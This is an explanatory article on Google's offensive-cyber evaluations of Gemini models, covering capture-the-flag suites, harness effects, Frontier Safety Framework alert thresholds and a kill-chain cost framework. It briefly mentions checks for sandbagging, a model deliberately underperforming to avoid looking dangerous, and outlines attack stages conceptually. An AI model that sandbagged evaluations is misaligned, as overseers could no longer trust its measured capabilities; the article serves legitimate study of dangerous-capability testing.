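# Offensive Cyber Tests of Google's Gemini Models and the Cyber Uplift Alert Threshold

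## Hacking tests, critical capability levels and alert thresholds

Gemini is Google's family of large language models. When Google builds a more capable Gemini model, it tests how much the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack and how far the model could get alone. It compares the results with danger levels in its Frontier Safety Framework, its published rules for detecting and handling severe risks from its most capable AI models. The only cyber level now in the Framework, Cyber Uplift Level 1, concerns models that help people carry out high-impact attacks. "Uplift" means how much a model improves on what an attacker could do without it, in skill, speed or cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's early-warning threshold for that level in 2025, and in October 2026 Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the level itself.

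### Capture-the-flag challenges

Most of Google's cyber tests use a format from hacking competitions, the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. The organiser hides a short string of text, the flag, in a file, a program or a deliberately vulnerable computer, and the player proves success by submitting the flag. A beginner's challenge could be a single file, note.txt, containing only the line `synt{uryyb}`. The player suspects that the organiser moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet, moves them back and gets `flag{hello}`. Marking takes no judgement because a program compares the submitted string with the right one.

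Researchers have turned such puzzles into standard tests for AI. In *InterCode*, Yang, Prabhakar, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) assembled 100 of them from picoCTF, a practice platform for students, and gave each an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. In one task, which *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reproduces, the player receives a public key and an encryption script and must break RSA, a widely used encryption method, three times. Others require little more than navigating a file system.

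Sources disagree on how hard the set is. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) puts picoCTF at high-school level, while *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) puts its hardest tasks at the level of a junior security professional. Google rates the whole set "easy". Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) defines easy as the level of a college student, medium as that of a graduate student and hard as that of an experienced cybersecurity professional. These grades appear in most of Google's results and are best read as approximate.

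A language model produces only text, so it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. It needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools and instructions. The harness sends the model the task description. The model replies with a command, the harness runs it and sends back the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. In the example above, the model might list the folder, print the file, run a one-line script to shift the letters and submit the result. The attempt ends when the model submits the right flag, gives up or runs out of steps. All this happens inside a container, a sealed-off virtual computer, because some of the commands needed for hacking would permanently damage a real one.

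This loop of acting and observing makes a large difference. Yang and colleagues measured it on a different kind of task, database queries. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 9.1% of them with a single attempt and 73.7% when it could see the result of each command and try again, for up to ten turns. Extra turns had limited benefit because, late in an attempt, the models often repeated earlier actions or failed to notice that an approach was not working.

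A CTF score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. For Gemini 2.5, Google used a simple harness that prompted the model to think about its plans and let it run Python scripts and commands in Bash, a standard command line. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a more elaborate harness for Gemini 3 Pro. At each step, the model had to summarize what it had just observed and check its strategy before making a single tool call, and it could also search the web. It was allowed more steps per attempt than the 40 given to earlier models.

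Some failures come from faults in the test itself. *Dynamic Risk Assessments* excluded 10 of the InterCode tasks as faulty. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google sampled transcripts and looked for 12 kinds of spurious failure, such as error messages from the test environment. It also ran automated checks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to avoid looking dangerous, and found none.

### When a challenge counts as solved

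A model's output is partly random, so two attempts at the same challenge can go differently. Google runs each challenge many times and counts it as solved if at least one of N attempts captures the flag. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that the challenge counts as solved is

1 − (1 − p)^N

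If a model has a 3% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt (p = 3%), allowing more attempts raises its chance of success without any improvement in the model. The challenge has about a 26% chance of counting as solved with 10 attempts, about 60% with 30, and about 95% with 100.

This rule is sensible for finding out what a model can do at all. An attacker who can easily retry needs only one success, and if successes are rare, the average over all attempts would be close to zero. Failure under this rule is also some evidence of a low success rate. If 75 attempts at a challenge all fail, the true rate is probably below about 4%, since a model with a 4% rate would capture the flag at least once in 75 attempts about 95% of the time.

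The rule does not measure reliability. A model that succeeds 3% of the time and one that succeeds 90% of the time will usually earn the same mark after 100 attempts. The difference would matter a good deal to an attacker, because failed attempts on a live network can alert its defenders. Unreliability also compounds over several stages of an attack. A model that gets each of five stages right half the time will complete all five in about 3% of its attempts.

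N has also changed over the years, which weakens comparisons between models. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google lists 10 to 30 attempts for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 200 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. It raised N to get a clearer signal on difficult tasks where success is rare, and it acknowledges that models can't be strictly compared when attempts, steps and tools have all changed. It argues that measuring the newest model well matters more, since older ones are further from the danger levels. That is reasonable as safety policy, but it makes the trend harder to interpret. For a challenge with p = 3%, going from 10 attempts to 75 raises the chance that it counts as solved from 26% to about 90%. The same change makes almost no difference on challenges where a model succeeds half the time or never.

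### From test scores to danger levels

Google uses its Frontier Safety Framework to judge how dangerous a model is, since the number of challenges the model solves does not show this by itself. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the framework on 17 May 2024 for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1, the current one, on 17 April 2026.

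The Framework centres on critical capability levels (CCLs), levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nothing were done to reduce it. To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a field, then the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. Version 1.0 had two cyber CCLs, one for automating attacks on weakly defended organisations and one for enabling amateurs to carry out severe attacks. Google has since reworded its cyber CCLs.

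Safeguards take time to build, so a developer has to start before a model reaches a critical capability level. Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* therefore called for early-warning evaluations, which are tests with a pass mark low enough that a model would pass them some time before it reached the level. Google aimed to run them for every sixfold rise in effective compute and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main training run. Effective compute combines a model's size, its training data, the computing power used to train it and improvements in algorithms into a single measure. By Google's rough estimate, a sixfold rise means a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

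The safety buffer is the distance between the pass mark and the critical capability level, and Google matched it to the testing schedule. Suppose a model would reach a critical capability level at 600 units of effective compute. Google would design the early-warning evaluations so that it was confident the model would pass them by 100 units. If it then tested at least once in every sixfold rise in effective compute, at least one test would fall between 100 and 600 units, and Google would see the model pass before it reached the level.

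The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on ability growing fairly smoothly with effective compute, which Google calls an approximate continuity assumption in *Gemini 2.5*. It also depends on somebody knowing how to recognize a model that is a factor of six short of the level before any model has reached it. A better harness can raise a model's scores with no new training. Google allowed for this on paper in version 1.0, which counts as part of a model's capabilities whatever "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding (roughly, a better harness) could get out of it.

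Version 1.0 also covered the case in which a model passed the early-warning evaluations before suitable safeguards were ready. Google wrote that it would then either "put on hold" further deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise early-warning evaluations. These protocols would ensure that no model reached a critical capability level without proper security and that no model at such a level was deployed without proper safeguards.

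### What an alert means

In the later documents, Google calls the pass mark an alert threshold and no longer sets fixed testing intervals. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, but can skip this for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. It reassesses later versions of the model only if they are materially more capable in a way that could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. The alert threshold need not be a test score, since Google may also base it on expert assessments and other information.

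Passing an alert threshold means that a model might reach the critical capability level before Google's next full assessment. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 but had not reached the level itself, and that a successor might do so within months.

It is now less clear how far below the critical capability levels Google sets its alert thresholds. In the Gemini 2.5 report of July 2025, Google described the thresholds as "significantly below" those levels, but in the glossary of version 3.1 it described them as "marginally earlier". Either wording may be loose, but taken at face value, an alert in 2026 leaves less room before the critical level than an alert in 2025 did.

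An alert obliges Google to assess how close the model is to the critical capability level, consult internal and external experts as needed, and draw up a response plan. Most plans centre on two kinds of safeguard. Security mitigations keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who stole them could remove the protections Google had trained in. Deployment mitigations limit what users can get from the model, for instance by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and closing accounts. But if Google judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the level, the plan may consist of updating the alert threshold.

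When the evidence does not settle whether a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), Google designates it as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. The designation can be temporary. Google initially could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model built for long reasoning, had reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. The next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not even reach the alert threshold in that field, but Google had revised the Framework by then, so the difference in status between the two models may reflect the new standard as well as the models themselves.

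When a model reaches a critical capability level, version 3.1 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. Google's internal governance body must accept the safety case before the model is released externally. For misuse risks such as cyber, version 3.1 requires deployment mitigations only for external releases, so Google may keep developing the model and using it internally without them. Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe, though it set none for cyber.

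Most of these decisions rest with Google. In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the new version overall. But the researcher criticised the Framework for leaving open who can block a deployment, what happens when internal teams disagree and when outside experts get a say. Alert thresholds raise the same problem, because Google sets them, runs most of the tests and may change the thresholds afterwards.

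### The Gemini models, 2023 to 2026

- December 2023: Gemini 1.0, which Google described in its technical report *Gemini* (2023).
- February 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- December 2024: Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Gemini 2.0 Pro following in February 2025.
- Late March 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune (2025).
- August 2025: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the subject of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August.
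- November 2025: Gemini 3 Pro.
- February 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro, the subject of Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).
- 30 September 2026: Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced as "rolling out soon". Cybersecurity defenders got it first, as Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October.

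## Gemini 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 in capture-the-flag tests

Google published its first cyber tests of Gemini in *Gemini*, the technical report on version 1.0. It tested Pro (the mid-sized model), Ultra (the largest model) and Gemini Advanced (a chatbot service that ran on Ultra), giving each a Bash shell and a range of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. Ultra and Gemini Advanced could solve various entry-level challenges, but all three struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning.

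Two other tests involved no flag. In one, a model had to recognize which patches (changes to a program's code) were related to security. In the other, it had to spot vulnerabilities in the source code of individual functions, the small units that make up a program. Both skills are useful to attackers. A security patch, for example, shows where the flaw was, and computers without the patch still have that flaw. Google described the models' accuracy on both tasks as "notably low".

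An inaccurate detector is of little use on real code, because most functions are safe. If 100 of a program's 10,000 functions are vulnerable, a model that flags 80% of the vulnerable ones and 20% of the safe ones will raise 80 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones. An attacker would have to check about 26 flagged functions to find each real flaw.

The low accuracy may also be partly due to missing information, because some flaws arise only from the way distant parts of a program interact and are hard to detect from a single function. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), a thesis on AI hacking agents, describes how researchers moved from single functions to whole code repositories as models became able to read more text at once.

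Google presented these tests as part of an early warning system that would show where to invest in safety. It only summarized the results and promised more detail in a later paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which Phuong and colleagues published in March 2024.

### The three suites

From 2024, Google used three sets of CTF challenges. The easiest was InterCode-CTF, the collection of student puzzles from picoCTF. Google used 81 of the original 100 puzzles for Gemini 1.0. It later removed five of those because they required internet access, which it did not allow for security reasons.

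Google wrote the second suite itself, and has since released it to the public. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, part of an open collection of AI tests, lists the topics of its 13 challenges:

- flaws in web applications and databases
- off-the-shelf exploits, which are ready-made attack programs for known flaws
- password cracking, which means recovering passwords from the scrambled form in which computers store them
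- password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts
- privilege escalation on Linux, which means turning a limited account into full control of the machine.

The third suite came from Hack the Box, a training platform for security professionals and hobbyists. On a typical practice machine, the player finds out which services are running, finds a flaw in one of them, uses it to get in, and then looks for a way to gain full control.

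| Suite | Google's grade | Challenges in the 2025 report | Results by Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | Easy | 76 | Nearly all solved |
| Google's in-house suite | Medium | 13 | Mostly solved |
| Hack the Box | Hard | 13 | Almost none solved |

Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 InterCode challenges, about 30%, according to *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* notes that Gemini 1.0 Ultra did only marginally better on this suite than Lemur-70B-Chat, a Salesforce model that anyone could download. An attacker would therefore have gained little, at least on simple puzzles, by choosing Google's best model over a free one.

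Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) charts two sets of results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It shows the scores from the original Gemini 1.5 report separately from newer ones because the model's performance had "increased significantly" in the meantime. Google thought the likely causes were better fine-tuning and a better harness.

Gemini 2.0 models then improved significantly on the in-house suite but made no further progress on Hack the Box. Google later found little difference between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 models on the two easier suites, InterCode and the in-house one. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 InterCode challenges and 11 of 13 in-house ones, so the best Gemini 2.0 results must have been close to that.

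Google was slower to publish results for Gemini 2.0 than for Gemini 1.0. The *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), dated four months after the model's release, lists Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the tests performed but gives no cyber scores.

### Why the early models failed

The pattern of results fits Google's explanation that Gemini 1.0 was weak at exploration and planning. A picoCTF puzzle may take one or two commands, while a Hack the Box machine takes a long series of them, and little in the early output shows which details will matter later. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* describes a similar problem with AutoAttacker, a system that used OpenAI's models to attack a simulated network. AutoAttacker's developers identified a central difficulty in the long chains of tasks that an attack must complete in the right order.

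Some of the failures probably came from the harness. In December 2024 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set out to show this in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. Palisade tested OpenAI models on 85 of the InterCode challenges, starting with a basic harness that allowed ten commands per challenge, showed the model only its last five steps and cut each output to 500 characters. With this harness GPT-4 solved 40 challenges with one attempt at each and 53 with ten.

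The researchers noticed that models often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. They allowed more turns, showed the model its full history and installed the tools models had tried to use. They also had the model write its reasoning before each command and added a separate planning step. The best setup, which used the newer models GPT-4o and o1-preview, solved 81 of the 85 challenges within five attempts.

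They then undid these changes one at a time. The system solved 78 challenges without the planning step, 77 with 10 turns instead of 30, and 71 with a smaller model choosing the commands. Planning contributed little here, presumably because the challenges require little of it. The system often needed only one or two turns. A high InterCode score is therefore weak evidence that a model has overcome the planning problem Google saw in Gemini 1.0.

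Palisade concluded that earlier studies, including Google's, had not drawn out the full abilities of the models they tested. That is plausible, but Palisade's experiment can't show how much better Gemini 1.0 would have done. It included no Gemini models, and GPT-4 solved 47% of the challenges in single attempts even with the basic harness, well above Gemini 1.0's 30%.

Contamination may explain part of that gap. Solutions to picoCTF puzzles circulate online, so a model may have seen some of the answers during training. When Palisade told its system to submit flags without solving the challenges, it still got nine right, although seven seemed easy enough to solve in a turn or two. In another case, while working on one challenge, the system used a web address from a different one and found that challenge's flag. The researchers suspected that OpenAI's training data included part of the suite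 and that this might have given GPT models an advantage over Gemini.

Google had its own evidence that early tests could understate what models could do. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores later rose, and in June 2024 Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, raised language models' scores on a set of Meta's hacking tests by giving the models better tools. Scores rose from 5% to 100% on one type of memory flaw and from 24% to 76% on another. Attackers can make similar improvements, since building better tools for a model requires only ordinary access to it.

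The weakness on long challenges did not last either. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th in one of 2025's hardest CTF competitions, ahead of 93% of the human competitors.

### Too easy and too hard

By mid-2025, scores on the three suites hardly showed whether new models were better at hacking than old ones. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google called the two easier suites "largely saturated", meaning that models had solved so many of the challenges that there was little room to improve. The third, Hack the Box, was still too difficult, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of its 13 challenges.

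The rule for counting a challenge as solved made this worse. One success was enough, which hid gains in reliability on easy challenges. The rule could also hide progress on very hard ones. If a model gets 30 attempts at such a challenge and its chance of success on each attempt rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, the chance that the challenge counts as solved is still only about 3%.

The suites were also small. If the 13 Hack the Box challenges were a random sample of similar ones, solving one would be compatible with a true solve rate from under 1% to about 36%. The in-house suite and Hack the Box also differed widely in difficulty, so a model could improve considerably between those two levels without solving more challenges in either suite.

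### What Google could conclude about risk

Google's early results suggested little danger. *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, an outside commentary from 2024, described the new Frontier Safety Framework as aimed at abilities much more advanced than those of Gemini 1.5 Pro or any that Google expected within a year. Google later wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical capability level. It did not reach one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 less than a year after Google announced the Framework.

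The three older suites could support only part of this conclusion. Google treated them as relevant to Cyber Autonomy Level 1, the level for models that automate attacks on weakly defended organisations. It reasoned that a model able to carry out a whole attack alone would also do well on CTF challenges, so a model that did poorly on them could not have reached that level. Good scores would not have proved that a model had reached it, because a real attack involves much that a CTF challenge leaves out, such as defenders who may notice the intruder.

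This form of argument is sound, but it depends on two questionable assumptions. The first is that the tests showed the model's best performance, which the harness experiments give reason to doubt. The second is that a real attacker would have to overcome the challenges the model fails. By Gemini 2.0 only the Hack the Box scores were still low, and Google regarded its hardest challenges as representative of real-world difficulty. Weakly defended organisations may be easier targets. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* points out that relatively inexperienced criminals already shut down essential services with tools they buy online. A model that had mastered ready-made exploits and password spraying, both included in the in-house suite, might be able to automate some of those attacks while still failing on Hack the Box.

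The level covered any model that could "drastically reduce the cost" of such attacks, and it mentioned full automation only as an example. A model that carried out most of an attack but left the hardest step to a person might therefore reach the level despite poor test scores.

Google acknowledged that the older suites could not rule out Cyber Uplift Level 1, because a model might speed up a human attacker in phases of an attack the challenges did not cover. An experienced intruder, for instance, gains nothing from a model's ability to crack a practice machine, but might save days if the model can research the target or write malware that avoids detection. The same objection applies to the level for enabling amateurs in version 1.0 of the Framework, so the suites could not rule out that level during the Framework's first months either.

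In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a Google DeepMind researcher described CTF challenges as "toy examples" of vulnerabilities, designed mainly for entertainment and training. The researcher said that the tests modelled the threats but were "definitely not" at the point where a result would justify radical action, and that developers still needed tests convincing enough to trigger it. In April 2025, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) introduced a framework that covered more of the attack chain, with a 50-challenge benchmark that Google first tried on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

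## The attack-chain framework and its test of Gemini 2.0 Flash

In March 2025 Google published a method for testing models on the parts of a cyberattack that its older challenges left out. Many attacks are possible today but rare, because they take skilled people weeks or months. Flynn and colleagues were concerned that if a model reduced the skill and time required, more people could carry out attacks and existing attackers could hit more targets. On this view, a good test shows which parts of an attack take less skilled work with a model's help, and how much less.

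### The stages of an attack

Google divided attacks into the seven stages of the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. In an invented ransomware attack on a hospital, the stages might go like this:

- **Reconnaissance:** the attacker finds out what software the hospital runs and who works in its accounts department.
- **Weaponization:** the attacker writes or adapts some malware and hides it in a document that looks like an invoice.
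- **Delivery:** the attacker emails the invoice to an accountant.
- **Exploitation:** the accountant opens it, and the malware uses a flaw in the word processor to start running.
- **Installation:** the malware changes the computer's settings so that it will survive a restart.
- **Command and control:** the malware contacts a server that the attacker runs and waits for instructions.
- **Actions on objectives:** the attacker copies the patient records, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

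Google added finer detail from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' methods kept by the non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK groups techniques, such as phishing, by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a network. Google assigned a selection of these techniques to the seven stages. For example, scanning a network came under reconnaissance, and encrypting stolen data before sending it out came under actions on objectives.

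Flynn and colleagues argued that catalogues like ATT&CK were not designed for attackers who use AI. MITRE has since begun to address this. Its *Updates* (2026) for October list new AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. According to its *Updates* (2026) for April, MITRE also split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, so a 2025 score for "evasion" no longer matches a single tactic.

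### Why one cheap stage is not enough

Suppose the attack on the hospital costs 100 units in all, and a model cuts the cost of weaponization and exploitation by 90% each.

| Stage | Cost without AI | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 10 | 10 |
| Weaponization | 40 | 4 |
| Delivery | 10 | 10 |
| Exploitation | 20 | 2 |
| Installation | 5 | 5 |
| Command and control | 5 | 5 |
| Actions on objectives | 10 | 10 |
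| **Total** | **100** | **46** |

The model has nearly eliminated the two most expensive stages, yet the whole attack is only 2.2 times cheaper. If both stages became completely free, the attack would still cost 40 units, a 2.5-fold saving. In general, if stage i costs cᵢ and the model removes a fraction rᵢ of that cost, then

saving factor = Σ cᵢ / Σ cᵢ(1 − rᵢ)

At the time, Google defined Cyber Uplift Level 1 roughly as a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack. To reach that level here, the model would have to cut the total from 100 units to 10. Delivery alone costs 10 units, so if that cost didn't fall, every other stage would have to cost nothing.

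A tenfold saving therefore usually requires a model to be good at nearly everything an attacker does. The exception is an attack in which one step accounts for nearly all of the cost. If finding an unknown software flaw took 95% of the budget, a model that found such flaws for free would make the attack 20 times cheaper, even if it didn't help with any other step.

The saving from a model also depends on the number of targets. Suppose an attacker spends 60 units once on malware and then 40 units on each target, and a model cuts only the cost per target, by 90%. With one target, the total falls from 100 to 64, a 1.6-fold saving. With 100 targets, it falls from 4,060 to 460, an almost ninefold saving. The same model could therefore help a criminal gang with hundreds of targets much more than a spy with one. A cost score for a single attack would not capture this difference, although scale is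 a large part of why Google worries about cost.

Cost is also an awkward measure of the help amateurs get. An expert who gets help with malware saves some weeks, but an amateur who could never have written it gains the ability to carry out a new attack, and a percentage saving doesn't describe that gain well.

### Choosing the attacks and finding the bottlenecks

Google's method has four steps:

1. Choose a set of attacks that represents the main threats.
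2. Find each attack's bottlenecks, the stages that cost the attacker much of the time, money or skill.
3. Test the model on the skills needed at those bottlenecks.
4. Convert the results into a cost differential score, an estimate of how much cheaper the model makes each attack.

For the first step, Google analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The records came from its Threat Intelligence Group and, according to Flynn and colleagues, covered 20 countries. Google chose seven types of attack based on patterns in the records.

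| Type of attack | What the attacker does | One of Google's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks people into giving up access or opening a malicious file | Democratic National Committee email leak, 2016 |
| Malware | Spreads harmful software | WannaCry ransomware, 2017 |
| Denial of service | Floods a service with traffic until it fails | Attack on GitHub, 2018 |
| Man-in-the-middle | Intercepts traffic between two parties | KRACK, a flaw in Wi-Fi encryption, 2017 |
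| SQL injection | Slips database commands into a website's input fields | TalkTalk data breach, 2015 |
| Zero-day attack | Uses a flaw unknown to those who could fix it | Stuxnet, 2010 |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers | Attacks on Roundcube webmail, 2024 |

The 12,000 records are good evidence of where attackers try to use AI but much weaker evidence of where it helps them, since an attempt may fail or save no time, effort or money. The seven attack types also overlap. For example, Stuxnet was both malware and a zero-day attack, and phishing often delivers malware. The list is therefore useful for checking coverage but would be a poor basis for adding up risk.

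Google looked for bottlenecks in two ways. It began with case files from Mandiant, its incident-response business, which reconstruct how real attacks unfolded, and listed the likely bottlenecks for each type of attack. For SQL injection, these include finding a vulnerable input field and getting commands past the firewall that protects a web application. For denial of service, they include generating enough traffic and hiding its source. Google paired each list with ways AI might help, such as writing more convincing phishing emails or producing variants of malware that detection software would miss. These were informed guesses, which Google did not measure at this stage.

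It then checked the list with a survey. Google picked 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the Equifax data breach and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. Ten of Google's offensive security experts each took two cases. For every stage, they estimated the days of work and direct spending a typical Google security expert would need to repeat the attack without AI. They gave ranges, rated their confidence and estimated the minimum a sophisticated attacker would need. Seven cases got two estimates, and the other six got one, which a second expert reviewed anonymously.

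Google converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any stage that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

| Stage | Cases where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
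| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The shares are almost certainly averages over all 13 cases, since they add up to about 100%. Google described at least some of these figures as averages over the cases in which a stage was a bottleneck, but that can't be right for the shares, because a bottleneck's share is at least 10% by definition and installation averages 3.2%.

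Read that way, the figures fit the arithmetic of the hospital example. If a model eliminated the cost of weaponization and reconnaissance, the total cost of an attack with this average profile would fall by a factor of about 2.2. For the total to fall more than tenfold, the model would have to eliminate the cost of the five most expensive stages. No real attack has exactly the average profile, but the figures suggest that costs are usually too spread out across stages for one skill to make the total collapse.

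The dollar figures are much less reliable than the ranking. The actions on objectives stage averages $525,000 with SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign that spread through a company's software updates, and $16,500 without it, so one case out of 13 changes the average by a factor of about 30. The salary doesn't affect each stage's share of the total, because it multiplies the days in every stage equally.

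More seriously, nobody compared the estimates with what attackers had actually spent. The experts all worked for one company and pictured a colleague carrying out the attack. They also had a description of what the original attackers had done. Someone who already knows which route worked can skip the dead ends, so the survey may understate costs, particularly for reconnaissance and finding flaws. The cases were also all famous, high-impact attacks, whereas the seven types include everyday crimes like phishing, where the costs may be distributed quite differently.

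Even so, the survey gave Google a better basis than convenience for choosing its tests. CTF suites had concentrated on exploitation, which accounted for less than a tenth of an attack's cost on average.

### How Gemini 2.0 Flash did

For the third step, Google took 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company that builds cyber tests for AI. Pattern Labs had not published them, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training, though it may have seen answers to the picoCTF challenges.

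There were three kinds of challenges. In some, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a single service or machine. In others, it had to carry out an operation without triggering detection software. The largest simulated a network in which the model had to scout, write code and manipulate services to reach a broader goal.

Google ran an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the challenges, once with its own harness and once with Pattern Labs' harness, to check that the findings did not depend on one set-up. The model could issue up to 30 shell commands per attempt. An attempt succeeded if the flag appeared anywhere in the model's commands, the computer's output or the model's own text. The model did not have to notice the flag or submit it. This avoided the problem Palisade had found with models that ran out of turns before submitting the flag.

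| Difficulty | What the challenges required | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Following basic instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting common flaws in new settings | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining two flaws | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several insights and difficult implementation | 1 of 12 |
| **Total** | | **11 of 50** |

Google initially reported that the model solved 12 challenges, including six of the eight easy ones and none of the hard ones. The totals are close, and in both versions the model struggled with anything above easy. But the versions differ on whether it solved any hard challenges, so the single reported success is weak evidence that it can.

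The first version also reported 209 successes in 1,270 attempts, or about 16%, with an average of about 25 attempts per challenge. If Google spread them evenly, the 12 solved challenges received about 305 attempts, and the model succeeded in more than two-thirds of those. It could therefore solve a few challenges fairly reliably and the rest hardly ever, so more attempts would probably not have changed the results much.

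Google also grouped the results by skill:

- Operational security, meaning avoiding discovery and hiding who is responsible: 40%
- Malware development: 30%
- Reconnaissance: 11.11%
- Vulnerability exploitation: 6.25%

This is the most interesting result in the test because the model did best in an area that earlier tests had mostly ignored. Flynn and colleagues argued that AI can be especially effective at evasion and at persistence, which means keeping long-term access to a system. The scores are consistent with that, but they come from few challenges. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, 6.25% could be one of 16 and 11.11% one of nine, so one more success would have doubled either score.

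Google suggested a more mundane explanation for the 40%, that these challenges depended less on long sequences of commands with exact syntax. Syntax was one of the model's two main weaknesses. It used the wrong options for a program or invented ones that did not exist, and these errors accumulated in tasks with many steps. Its other weakness was strategy. It fell back on generic approaches or kept trying small variations on something that had already failed. Yang and colleagues had seen much the same behaviour in older models on database queries two years earlier.

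The operational security score is also the one that the test's artificial setting affects most. Some challenges included software that detects intruders, unlike most CTF challenges. But Google described no human defenders, who can investigate a faint alert, compare it with others and change the defences during an attack. Evading detection software in a small test network is useful to an attacker, but it doesn't show that a model could stay hidden in a company's network for months. Google acknowledged the broader problem, noting that CTF challenges typically offer one machine or a few, while a real intruder faces a large network and has to decide what is worth attacking.

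Real attacks could also be easier than the test, because attackers can pick weakly defended targets. The test has no defenders, so its scores are hard to translate into real-world danger, and it is unclear whether they overstate or understate it.

Google concluded that the model lacked the skills to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. The evidence supports that well for Gemini 2.0 Flash working alone, with 30 commands at a time. Flynn and colleagues made a broader claim, that "present-day AI models" were unlikely to give attackers such capabilities "in isolation". The published scores are weak support for a claim about models in general, because they come from one model, the smaller and faster member of its family. The, words "in isolation" also exclude the case most relevant to uplift, in which a person works with the model, corrects its syntax and gets it out of loops. A moderately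 skilled person could help with both of the model's main weaknesses.

### The missing cost score

The fourth step was supposed to turn these results into costs, but Google gave no figure for how much cheaper any attack becomes. It published a heatmap, a grid shaded to show where a model might cut costs, with the attack stages along one side and the types of attack along the other. The heatmap covers six of the seven types, leaving out cross-site scripting.

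The share of an expert's effort that a model saves can differ from its solve rate. Suppose a task takes an expert ten days, and setting up a model to try it and checking the result takes one day. If the model succeeds 20% of the time, the expert still has to do the task in the other 80% of cases, so the expected effort is 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 days, a saving of 10%. At a 90% success rate, the expected effort falls to two days, a fifth of the original time. The result depends heavily on how long checking takes, which CTF challenges don't measure because the flag proves success immediately. Malware is harder to check because it may seem to work but still fail on the target's computers or set off an alarm.

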